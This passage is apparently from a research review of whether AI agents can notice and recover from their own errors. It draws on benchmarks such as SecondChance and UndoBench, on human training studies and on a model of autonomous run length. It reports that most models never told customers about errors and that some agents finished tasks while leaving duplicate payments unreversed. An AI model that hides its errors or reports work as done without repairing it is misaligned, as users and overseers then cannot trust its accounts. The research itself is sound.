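Agents make different errors at different points, so a record of ordinary runs cannot show which agent is best at recovering. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) therefore had 12 models continue from identical errors. They drew the errors from 4,568 attempts by ten open models at three kinds of task: customer service with a simulated customer, scripted series of requests, and chores in personal apps. They chose 129 errors, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and restored the exact situation just after each one. Many of these errors give no sign of trouble because the tool reports success.

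Each model continued from each error under four conditions. It was given no help, told that an earlier action was a mistake, told which action was wrong, or given a repair plan. The plan described the error and how to undo it, if the researchers had found a way.

Dokme and colleagues scored correction and complete recovery separately. Correction means the error's effect is gone at the end of the run. Complete recovery also requires the agent to finish the task without damaging anything it should have left alone. In customer service, the agent must also follow company policy, meet the customer's request, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error. The table shows how often the best model and all 12 models together succeeded.

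| | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol, correction | 21% | 21% | 27% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, complete recovery | 16% | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| All models, correction | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| All models, complete recovery | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

These rates understate what is possible, because 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and the researchers did not know whether another 57 could be fixed. On the customer-service errors and scripted requests with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol completely recovered 54 percent of the time with a plan. But 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix were never corrected by any model in any condition.

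### The gap between GPT-6.1-sol and the rest

The next best model without help, Gemma-4-31B, completely recovered only 3 percent of the time. GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt the app tasks, so the two percentages cover different errors, but the models can be compared within each kind of task. In customer service, GPT-6.1-sol completely recovered from 8 of the 38 errors without help, while the other 11 models never did in 417 runs. On the scripted requests, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 4 errors and Gemma-4-31B from 3. When both were given a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 7 and Gemma-4-31B from 9.

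GPT-6.1-sol's large lead is therefore specific to customer service. If it had a much stronger general capacity for recovery, we would expect it to lead clearly on the scripted requests too, though 37 errors are too few to rule out a moderate advantage there.

The models also differed in how often they disclosed errors. On the customer-service errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74 percent of its runs without a plan. No other model did so in more than 6 percent, even when it had been told which action was wrong. The requirement to tell the customer doesn't explain the gap in recovery, because the other models also corrected none of the customer-service errors without a plan.

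Admitting an error and fixing it were separate behaviors. The plan included an instruction to explain the error to the customer. With this plan, the small model gpt-oss-20b explained the error in 61 percent of its runs but corrected nothing. When the wrong action had been identified, GPT-6.1-sol usually fixed the error before telling the customer.

### Correcting an error and finishing the task

Models rank differently on correction than on complete recovery. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26 percent of the customer-service errors but never completely recovered, because it never met the customer's request. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B corrected 8 percent but completely recovered from 5 percent. On the scripted requests, GPT-6.1-sol corrected more errors than Gemma-4-31B (43 percent compared with 30) but completely recovered from fewer.

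How closely correction and complete recovery are related depends on the task. For runs with a plan, the published counts give a correlation between the two scores of 0.89 on the scripted requests but only 0.01 in customer service. These figures leave out GPT-6.1-sol, whose high scores would dominate the calculation, and neither is precise, because there are only 11 models and few recoveries. A model can't recover completely without making the correction, so some positive correlation should arise automatically. Its absence in customer service suggests that skill at the rest of the task decided the outcome.

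An agent can also finish a task without undoing its error. In the app tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and in some of these the agent never reversed a duplicate payment. In a supporting experiment, Dokme and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol three times from each of 18 fixable customer-service errors. Without help, GPT-5.5 passed the benchmark's test in 36 of 54 runs but corrected no errors. GPT-6.1-sol passed in 50 runs and corrected 27 errors.

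GPT-5.5 corrected 29 errors when it had a plan, so an inability to carry out repairs does not fully explain why it corrected only one when told exactly which action had been wrong. It may have lacked the ability to work out the repair, or its habits or priorities may have led it not to go back once the customer's request was under way. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

Many agents can continue well from a good position but cannot get back to one by themselves. In another experiment, on 18 scripted requests, the researchers corrected the agent's error before it continued. The success rate was 44.4 percentage points higher than when agents were left unaided, although agents undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) similarly found that desktop agents did better after being returned to an ideal earlier state than after an ordinary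 reset.

The main limitation of *SecondChance* for comparing agents is that most models continued from another model's work. The conversation presented the error as their own, but they might never have made it themselves. The main experiment also ran each combination only once.

### When it helps to know where the error is

Knowing where an error was did not enable most models in *SecondChance* to repair it, although Tyen and colleagues' experiments had suggested that it would. Out of 455 customer service runs, the 12 models together corrected 9 errors without help, 11 with a notice and 14 with the location. GPT-6.1-sol made all of these corrections. With a repair plan, the total rose to 54. On the scripted requests, the models corrected 11 errors in each of the first three conditions and 72 with a plan.

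The desktop experiments in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* gave a different result. The study restarted six models from 2,250 points at or after their own errors, in long tasks that often involved several applications. A run counted as a recovery only if it met every requirement of the task. The three strongest models, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, recovered from 18.0 percent of these points without help. Telling them that they had made an error raised this rate by 6.3 percentage points, while telling them where the error was roughly doubled it, adding 18.8 points. Telling the three weaker models where the error was added only 1.3 to 4.7 points.

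Together, the two studies suggest that finding the error is the main obstacle mostly for models that can already repair it, while weaker models still have trouble with the repair once the error is found. In *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol also benefited from each additional level of help in customer service, where its complete recoveries rose from 21 percent to 24, 29 and then 34 percent.

The most useful kind of help also depended on the kind of error. In runs that restarted immediately after an error, 33 of the 48 unaided recoveries in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* were from slips in execution, such as a wrong click. Telling agents that an error had occurred added 15 recoveries, 13 of them from errors in reading the screen. Also telling them where the error was added 23 more, 19 of them from planning errors. No agent recovered from a planning error without help.

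This matches Rizzo and colleagues' account of how people notice errors, in which people can catch slips by checking an action against their intention but can't catch a wrong intention that way. Planning errors are the most relevant to the question of a single capacity because they call for replanning, and they were the hardest for agents to notice.

Finding an error did not ensure a repair. When the error lay in an earlier application, unaided agents went back to that application in 33 percent of runs and otherwise tried to patch the later results. Agents that were told where the error was went back in 93 percent. But only about one in ten of the agents that went back recovered, whatever help they had.

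Agents also recovered less often when the error was further back. Each agent could see only its 20 most recent screenshots, and no model recovered when the error was 25 steps back and out of view. Recovery was already very rare at 20 steps, with 5 successes in 247 runs, so the drop between 20 and 25 steps was smaller than the paper's term "collapse" suggests. Some of the decline is surely due to lost evidence, which would be a limit of memory rather than of the ability to recognize errors.

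### Does one recovery lead to another?

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied how agents handle several errors in the same run. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models annotated the errors, and three researchers checked the annotations by hand. An agent counts as recovering from an error if it resolves that error, whether or not it completes the task.

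By this looser definition, agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52 percent. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9 percent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6 percent. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent never visibly recognized the error. For example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages may eventually pick the right product without showing any sign that it noticed the repetition. So in this study, as in software repair, recovery did not always require noticing the error.

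Duan and colleagues then looked at 613 pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the first before making the second. Agents recovered from 76.0 percent of second errors when they were the same type as the first, and 47.5 percent when they were a different type. The researchers suggest that an agent can reuse what it learned from the first recovery when it makes a similar error.

The same gap could appear without any learning, because some types of error are easier to recover from than others. Suppose agents recover from half of all error types 90 percent of the time and from the other half 20 percent of the time. If an agent has just recovered from an error, the chance that the error was an easy type is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent. The agent would then recover from the next error of the same type 77 percent of the time (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2), compared with 55 percent for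 an error of a random type.

Duan and colleagues did not compare errors of the same type with and without an earlier recovery, so their results cannot separate learning from difficulty. The pairs also overlap, because a run with many errors contributes the same recovery several times.

Agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type, slightly below the 52 percent for all errors. If some agents, or some runs, were generally good at recovering, this rate should have been above average. The result counts against a strong general capacity, although later errors leave less time to recover and runs with several errors probably involve harder tasks.

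### Which tasks each model can rescue

The three models that did the desktop tasks rarely managed to recover from every error on the same tasks. Among tasks where all three made errors and at least one recovered from all of its own, all three did so in 7.8 percent and only one did in 52.9 percent. This seems to show that each model has its own strengths, but chance would produce much the same result. If each model had a 40 percent chance of full recovery on every task, independently of the others, the expected figures would be

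all three: 0.4³ / (1 − 0.6³) = 8 percent

only one: 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² / (1 − 0.6³) = 55 percent

We need the division because the pool leaves out tasks that no model fully recovered. Without knowing each model's actual rate, we cannot say whether the overlap is larger or smaller than expected by chance. The models also made different errors on the same task, so a model may have failed only because its error was harder to fix.

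Agents completed 60.0 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent when they recovered from only some, and 20.6 percent when they recovered from none. Part of this difference comes from how the runs are grouped. A run can show partial recovery only if it contains at least two errors, and harder tasks tend to produce both more errors and more failures. Some errors also do not affect the outcome, since agents completed about a fifth of tasks without recovering from any of their errors.

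### Is recovery different from task competence?

If the models that are best at a task are also the best at recovering from errors in it, we may not need a separate capacity to explain recovery. Across the six models in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, success from a clean start had a rank correlation of 0.89 with recovery and 0.94 with noticing. The rank correlation between noticing and recovery, calculated from the published rates, was also 0.94.

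These correlations support the within-task claim for models, but they have the same problem as correlations between benchmarks. The models' success rates ranged from 5.1 to 85.0 percent, so almost any two skills would rank them similarly. Comparing models of similar competence is more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 had success rates of 68.9 and 66.9 percent, but Claude Opus 4.8 recovered about twice as often (23.7 versus 12.0 percent). Some of this difference may arise because each model continued from its own failures, so the two faced different errors.

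*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery more directly by running each task twice, once normally and once with an injected fault. In the main experiment, the fault was a lost confirmation. For instance, a payment goes through, but the agent receives an error message instead of a receipt. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice. The researchers counted a run as a recovery only if it achieved the goal without duplicate or missing effects, and they calculated the recovery rate among tasks that the agent had solved without the fault.

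Sah and colleagues conclude that competence and recovery are distinct. Two small Llama models solved 83.5 percent of the tasks normally, but recovered in 46.7 percent of the cases they had otherwise solved. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, solved 79.2 percent normally and recovered in 21.5 percent when the recovery method was simply to retry the failed call.

Their other experiments suggest that much of the gap comes from outside the models. With the same two newer models and the same retry method, recovery was 78.4 percent when the fault occurred before the system had changed anything, but zero on four tasks where the fault could interrupt a change halfway. When the researchers made retrying safe by having every server recognize and ignore repeated requests, recovery after a lost confirmation rose to 97.2 percent, although the models were no better at diagnosing faults.

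*UndoBench* shows that an agent's success under normal conditions is a poor predictor of its success when faults are injected. It provides much weaker evidence that the model has a separate recovery ability. The injected faults also produce error messages, so the benchmark cannot test whether an agent notices its own errors when no message appears.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a related measure called fault robustness, which is accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. For the Llama models in *UndoBench*, it would be 0.39 / 0.835, or about 0.47. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that gains in capability brought only small gains in overall reliability, which also includes consistency between runs and how well a model predicts its own failures. This suggests that robustness does not improve automatically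 with capability, but the result does not isolate recovery from an agent's own errors.

### What recovery scores leave out

The five main studies count quite different things as recovery, so their rates say little about which agents are better.

| Source | Errors | What counts as recovery | Rate without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | The agent's own | The agent solves the whole task | 30.5% |
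| Dokme and colleagues | Mostly another model's | The agent undoes the error, finishes the task and, in customer service, discloses the error | 2% |
| Duan and colleagues | The agent's own | The agent resolves the particular error | 52% |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | The agent's own, from failed runs | The agent meets every requirement of the task | 4.5% |
| Sah and colleagues | Injected faults | The agent reaches the goal with no duplicate or missing effects | 46.7% |

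The selection of errors matters as much as the definition. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* used only errors from runs that ended in failure, which leaves out every error that an agent had already fixed itself. Duan and colleagues included those errors, so their rate was bound to be higher.

Some measures of recovery can look good even when almost every attempt fails. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently experiments identify the best way to recover. They restarted three GPT-5.6 models from 12 failed terminal tasks and had them retry, verify the work or hand over to a new agent. For one model, two trials agreed on the best option 85.4 percent of the time, but the selected options succeeded in only 1.4 percent of fresh attempts. The trials agreed because every option had failed in both, leaving a three-way tie.

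The problem goes beyond ties at zero. Suppose one method of recovery works 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent. In a single trial of each, the first wins outright with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. These probabilities are the same if the methods work only 20 and 10 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), so a record of which method won cannot distinguish the two cases. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the average success rate, success on fresh attempts, and how often every option fails.

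Correlations across models are also less informative when nearly all the models fail. Eleven of the 12 models in *SecondChance* corrected none of the customer-service errors without a plan. Because these models all scored zero, their scores can't be used to tell whether models that are better at noticing errors are also better at correcting them, even if they differ in both abilities. A useful test would need errors ranging from some that weak models can fix to some that strong models cannot.

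## Training experiments: whether correction learnt on one task carries to another

Scores on two tasks can correlate because of a common cause, such as intelligence in people or training compute in models, even if the tasks share no process. Training experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers randomly assign who practises. If noticing errors and replanning is a single capacity, training it on one task should improve performance on others.

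A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the training may have improved only the practised task and left any general capacity unchanged. Memorizing a route through a town, for example, makes someone faster on that route without improving their sense of direction. A null result therefore counts against a general capacity only if the training improved something beyond the practised task. Researchers call improvement on similar, unpractised tasks near transfer and improvement on different tasks far transfer, though they draw the line between the two in different places.

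### Training memory and control in people

Most human studies train working memory or executive function. Researchers usually report the benefit as an effect size, the difference in average scores between the trained group and a comparison group, measured in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.5, the average trained person scores higher than about 69 percent of the comparison group.

*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training helped less on tests that were less like the practised task. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gives the effects as about 0.8 on tasks nearly identical to the training, 0.3 on other working memory tests, and less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

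The choice of comparison group affects these figures. People who have trained for weeks may expect to improve and try harder on the second test than people who have done nothing. A treated (or active) control group, which spends the time on some other activity, reduces this difference. According to *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, the meta-analysis found an effect on adults' nonverbal ability of 0.20 against untreated controls but only 0.10 against treated ones. Even 0.10 may be too high, because the five largest effects behind it came from groups of fewer than 20 people who took a single test of nonverbal ability. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell, for no clear reason, by more than the trained group's rose.

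Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains on the distant tests. If better working memory improved reasoning, the two gains should have risen together.

Later reviews mostly agree. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, examined 50 studies of a commercial memory-training program and found far transfer consistently close to zero. *School-based language, math, and reading interventions for executive functions* (2026) describes the effects of executive function training on school achievement as limited. However, the review *Metacognition* cites one meta-analysis in which training had significant near and far effects in adults.

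A more direct test of a single capacity is whether training one executive function improves the others. Kassai, Futo and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Experimental Evidence on the Near- and Far-Transfer Effects*, collected 38 randomized studies of children aged 12 or under who practised working memory, inhibition or switching. Training had an effect of 0.44 on unpractised tests of the same ability, but only 0.11 on tests of the other abilities. The 0.11 effect was not statistically significant, and its p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.25.

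That is less than we would expect if the training had strengthened a common executive factor. In Miyake and colleagues' study of students, updating loaded on such a factor at 0.92, inhibition at 0.69 and switching at 0.61. If training improved updating only by strengthening that factor, inhibition should have gained 75 percent as much as updating (0.69 / 0.92) and switching 66 percent as much. With a gain of 0.44 in updating, the other two would have gained about 0.3, which is outside the interval. Training inhibition or switching in the same way should have helped the other abilities at least that much. The calculation is rough because it applies students' loadings to children, but children's executive functions are usually less distinct than adults', so the expected transfer would be larger.

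The children's training therefore seems to have had a fairly specific effect. Kassai and colleagues counted card sorting and the Tower of London as tests of switching, so the result is relevant to replanning. It is less relevant to noticing errors, which these programs did not set out to teach.

### Training people to judge their own answers

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tried to train people's judgement of their own answers. In eight online sessions, 61 adults chose the brighter of two images 2,160 times and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each choice. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep them near 75 percent correct. A control group of 32 earned points for handling harder images. The other 29 earned points when their confidence matched their accuracy, using the formula

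score = 1 − (accuracy − p)²

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the confidence rating converted to a probability. The four ratings counted as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Before and after the training, everyone also did a memory task, in which they picked the image they had seen before. The confidence-trained group's scores rose by a similar amount in both tasks, although it had received no feedback on memory. The data favoured equal gains over unequal gains by about ten to one. This seems clear evidence of a general capacity.

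However, people can raise this score without getting any better at telling which of their answers are wrong. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time will average 0.64 if they always choose the second-lowest rating, and 0.81 if they always choose the second-highest. The trained group's confidence did rise early in the training. Their metacognitive efficiency also improved, but the evidence on whether this extended to memory was inconclusive. If the training had strengthened one capacity to different degrees in different people, we would expect those who gained most in the brightness task to have tended to gain most in the memory task. They did not, but with 29 people, the study could easily have missed such a pattern.

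Mazancieux and colleagues had argued that the correlations they found between tasks supported the idea that training people's efficiency in one area would improve it in another. Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, questioned whether the training had improved efficiency at all. They pointed out that rewards for accurate confidence began only in the second session, and that the meaning of the ratings changed at the same time. A guess between two images is right half the time, so in the first session people had reason to use the lowest rating for a guess. From the second session, the points system scored that rating as certainty of being wrong, so people had reason to raise their ratings.

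In the original data, the trained group's confidence jumped between the last five trials of the first session and the first five of the second, before training could have had much effect. From the second session on, the trained group's efficiency did not increase significantly more than the control group's.

Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a scale that ran from a guess to certainty. After 18 people had finished, the evidence against any effect of training reached odds of at least five to one, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for stopping. A modest benefit remains possible, because the sample was small and they compared it with the original study's control group rather than a new one.

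The corrected scale also gave people no way to report that they knew they had pressed the wrong button, because its lowest rating meant a guess. The replication therefore tests whether people can learn to judge their uncertainty, and is weaker evidence about whether they can learn to notice errors.

Training can improve planning too, at least on the practised task. In the first experiment of *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, giving people feedback on how they planned worked better than giving them feedback on their moves or letting them practise without feedback. But the training and the test used the same three-step planning task, so this experiment does not show transfer.

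### Learning by making errors

Error management training has produced larger effects on new problems. In a typical course, trainees get basic information about a computer program and then work alone on tasks too hard for them, so they inevitably make errors. The trainer doesn't help, but encourages them to think about each error, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" A comparison group usually follows step-by-step instructions that prevent errors, or explores the program without this encouragement.

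*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. The overall effect of error management training was 0.44, and the effect on tests given after the training was 0.56. On tasks that differed in structure from the training tasks and required trainees to change what they had learned, the effect was 0.80, which means the average trainee would do better than 79 percent of the comparison group. The comparison groups also received training, so these effects are not differences between trained and untrained people.

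Not all of the studies found a benefit. In one, on an electronic search task, people who followed step-by-step instructions did better by about 0.75, and in another, on a decision-making task, people told to avoid errors did better by 0.50. Feedback may explain some of the variation. Keith's dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, reports that the benefit tended to be larger on tasks with clear feedback, with an effect of 0.57. Rahman and colleagues give a similar explanation for why AI agents recover more often in software repair, where tests expose their errors.

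Keith and Frese found in earlier research that the training makes people more likely to control their frustration and to plan, monitor and revise their approach. These habits would be useful on almost any task. Another explanation is that the trainees learned more about the program by exploring it, and would handle errors no better in an unfamiliar one. Most of the studies taught software, and a new kind of problem in familiar software is much more like the training than remembering images is like judging brightness. The effect of 0.80 is therefore good evidence that people can learn to adapt a skill, but it does not show that they would handle errors better in an unrelated field.

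### Teaching models with planted errors

Tsui suggests that models rarely correct themselves because their training examples contain few corrections. If so, an obvious remedy is to add errors to the examples, each followed by a correction. Developers of a self-driving model did something similar when the model, trained only on good driving, drifted toward the edge of its lane. They shifted the camera's position at random during training and taught the model to steer back.

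In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach self-correction to three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model learned to multiply four-digit numbers or to solve four-by-four Sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the examples, the researchers inserted a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before each of one to four correct steps. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction but not the error.

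This improved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku it added about 10 points for two of the models and nothing for the third. To find out why, Wu and colleagues had the trained models continue from solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were planted, and others were natural errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct examples.

The models recognized most of the planted errors but far fewer of the natural ones. Recognition fell from 94 to 8 percent for the Qwen model in Sudoku and from 83 to 20 percent for the Gemma model in multiplication. In multiplication, the Qwen model still recognized 78 percent of natural errors, but it corrected only 40 percent of them, compared with 99 percent of planted ones. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original wrong step a quarter of the time.

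An unrealistic mix of planted errors does not explain this. Wu and colleagues compared 100 natural multiplication errors from each model with 10,000 planted ones generated at the same point in the solution. At least 95 percent of the natural errors appeared among the planted ones, with exactly the same digits. Difficulty of checking does not explain it either, since Sudoku moves are easy to check and recognition fell most on Sudoku.

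A more likely explanation is that a planted error contradicts what the model would have calculated, while a natural error agrees with it. A model that would have written 96,252 has a basis for rejecting 106,252, but one that would have written 106,252 itself has nothing to compare the number with. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma was better at rejecting other people's wrong answers than its own. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the models had learned to catch slips but caught far fewer mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong.

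Correction therefore failed to transfer even from planted to natural errors in the same task. The models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might generalize better.

### Learning from a model's own errors

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The errors in these attempts are the model's own. When the model notices an error, fixes it and gets the right answer, training reinforces the whole sequence. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why reinforcement learning has succeeded where training on planted errors failed, though they did not use reinforcement learning themselves. They cite Kumar and colleagues (2024), who used it to train models to recognize and correct their own errors.

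Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose a model can solve a problem only by correcting an error, and does so in 5 percent of its attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has a 56 percent chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁶). If the model corrects itself in only 0.1 percent of attempts, the chance falls to 1.6 percent, and nearly every group contains no success to reinforce. The method is therefore better suited to strengthening an ability to correct errors than to creating one. This is consistent with Ward and colleagues' finding that the base version of Llama already had an internal signal related to backtracking, which only the reasoning version used.

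Comparisons of finished models give only indirect evidence on whether correction learned in maths or code carries over to other work. Cheng and colleagues' confidence directions worked across subjects, which suggests a shared control over backtracking, but their models may have practised all of those subjects in training. A direct test would give two copies of one model the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on maths problems that reward correction and the other on maths problems too easy to need it. If the first copy then caught more of its own errors than the second when booking travel, without rejecting more correct steps, correction would have transferred.

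Imitation can also increase recovery if the examples come from real work. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's terminal runs and varied how much of each run it learned from. The model succeeded after a failure had appeared in 61 attempts when trained on the shortest excerpts, and in 83 when trained on the longest, which were four times as long.

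Successes in which the failure never appeared also rose, from 17 to 27, and the share of successes that involved recovery stayed between 74 and 78 percent at all four lengths. The extra training may therefore have improved the model's terminal skills in general, rather than its ability to recover specifically. The longest excerpts produced no more successes than excerpts three-quarters as long, but successful runs took an average of 12.7 rounds instead of 10.8. Dang and colleagues interpret this as over-persistence, in which the agent carries on longer than it needs to.

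A refined method, which trained first on short excerpts and then on selected longer ones, raised the number of successful attempts from 64 to 73 on one further benchmark and from 137 to 155 on another. Both benchmarks consist of terminal tasks, so this is near transfer.

### A verifier trained to find other agents' errors

Rahman and colleagues separated finding errors from doing the work by training Scout, a verifier, meaning a model that only judges. Scout has 4 billion parameters and learned from 1,904 runs of terminal and software repair tasks, with every step labelled right or wrong. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, was given the labels and wrote an explanation for each one. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations. It then wrote its own and was rewarded when its verdicts matched the labels.

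The reward had to discourage Scout from approving everything, because about 91 percent of the labelled steps were right. For a run that contained errors, most of the reward depended on

step score = share of right steps approved × share of wrong steps flagged

A verifier that approved every step would score 1 × 0 = 0, because it would approve all of the right steps but flag none of the wrong ones. Averaging the two shares instead would have given it 0.5. A verifier that approved 90 percent of right steps and flagged half of the wrong ones would score 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Because approving or flagging every step would score 0, Scout had to learn to tell right steps from wrong ones.

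To test whether Scout could help agents, the researchers had it choose the best of several finished attempts at each task. They left science tasks out of its training to test for transfer. The last column of the table shows how much of the original failure rate Scout's choices removed.

| Kind of work | In Scout's training | Success with one attempt | Success with Scout's choice | Failures removed |
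|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | Yes, most of the runs | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| Software repair | Yes, fewer runs | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| Analysis of biological data | No | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

The benefit declines with distance from the training, as it does in research on working memory. But the rows also differ in other ways. Choosing can help only when at least one attempt has succeeded, and on hard science tasks all 16 attempts may have failed. The terminal benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain amounts to seven or eight tasks. The software gain also depends on the baseline, which is the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash, another agent in the comparison, solved 76.8 percent of the software tasks without Scout.

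Larger models made worse choices than Scout. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices succeeded 84.3 percent of the time on terminal tasks and 75.8 percent on software repair. Training Scout on a few thousand labelled runs made up for a large difference in size, which suggests that finding errors is partly separate from general ability.

The improvement in science is evidence that noticing errors transferred to a new field, because choosing an attempt requires only an overall judgement of each run. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout could also locate errors in science runs, but errors are easier to locate there. The runs average 10 steps, and GPT-5.5, which had no such training, found the exact first error in 63.2 percent of the faulty ones, about twice its rate on terminal tasks. Scout judges other agents' work without correcting it, so its results do not show that an agent with the same training would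 catch its own errors or replan after them.

### A habit of checking and a skill at finding faults

Training could improve error-handling by making a person or model check more often, or by making each check more accurate. A habit of checking should transfer to new tasks more easily, because rechecking requires no knowledge of the task, whereas recognizing a fault in, for example, a gene analysis requires knowing what a correct one looks like.

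The human results fit this idea loosely. Carpenter and colleagues' participants carried a new way of using the confidence scale from a brightness task to a memory task, but the evidence that better discrimination also carried over was equivocal. Error management training teaches a routine for responding to errors, and its benefits were largest on new kinds of problem. Neither experiment measured the habit and the skill separately across unrelated fields.

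Adding "Wait" shows how much a prompt to check can help a model that already has the knowledge to fix its error. But Wu and colleagues' training taught models a skill mostly limited to planted errors, rather than a general habit of checking. If the models had learned to announce errors indiscriminately, they would have done so as often after natural errors as after planted ones, and they did not. Scout's skill extended further, perhaps because it learned from real errors that several agents had made in two kinds of work. Keith and Frese describe a similar effect of variety in people. In a 1979 experiment, people who practised three movements in random order did worse during practice than people who practised them one at a time, but better on a new task afterwards.

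A habit of checking is also less useful without the skill to tell wrong steps from right ones. About 94 of every 1,000 steps in the runs labelled for Scout's training were wrong. Suppose an agent learned to question its own steps and, in an unfamiliar field with the same error rate, objected to 80 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones. For every 1,000 steps, it would raise 75 justified objections and 181 false alarms, so about seven in ten objections would be unfounded. Each false alarm would take time to deal with, and some would lead the agent to undo good work. Transfer experiments therefore need to count false alarms on the new task as well as errors caught. Wu and colleagues did not count needless corrections, so a model that only objected more often could appear to have learned to find faults.

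## How suddenly long unsupervised work could appear

An agent that catches and repairs its errors can work alone for longer than one that doesn't. Given the arithmetic of long runs, long autonomous work could arrive suddenly or gradually, whether error-handling is a single capacity or several skills.

### Run length without recovery

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the chance of completing N steps is p^N. At 99 percent per step, this chance drops below one half at 69 steps and is 5 percent at 300. At 99.9 percent per step, it drops below one half at 693 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

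Researchers often measure tasks by how long they take humans instead of by the number of steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time. To measure length, they timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. The time horizon would then be a half-life, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

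Ord regards this pattern as indirect evidence that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But an agent that recovers often can produce almost the same pattern.

### Adding recovery

Suppose an agent is always in one of three states: on course, off course because of an error it can still repair, or past the point of repair. While on course, it makes an error with probability q at each step. While off course, it repairs the error with probability r at each step, or the error becomes fatal with probability b. The mean number of steps before a fatal error is

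mean run = (r + b) / (b × q) + 1 / b

We can derive this by counting errors. On average, an error takes 1/q steps to appear and lasts 1/(r + b) steps. A share b/(r + b) of errors is fatal, so the average run contains (r + b)/b errors. Suppose q is 0.03, about the rate at which Rahman and colleagues' software agents went wrong after a correct step. If r is 0.2 and b is 0.05, one error in five is fatal. The average run then contains five errors, each taking about 33.3 steps to appear and lasting 4 steps, so it runs for about 187 steps.

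The table shows the mean run for two kinds of task, with q at 0.03 in both.

| Repair rate (r) | Errors become fatal at 0.05 per step | Each error is repaired or fatal at once (b = 1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 steps | 34 steps |
| 0.2 | 187 steps | 43 steps |
| 0.5 | 387 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.9 | 653 steps | 343 steps |
| 0.99 | Impossible, since r + b would exceed 1 | 3,433 steps |

When errors linger, run length rises steadily, by 67 steps for each 0.1 increase in the repair rate. When the agent gets only one chance to repair each error, run length hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. In that case, raising the repair rate from 0.9 to 0.99 makes runs ten times as long.

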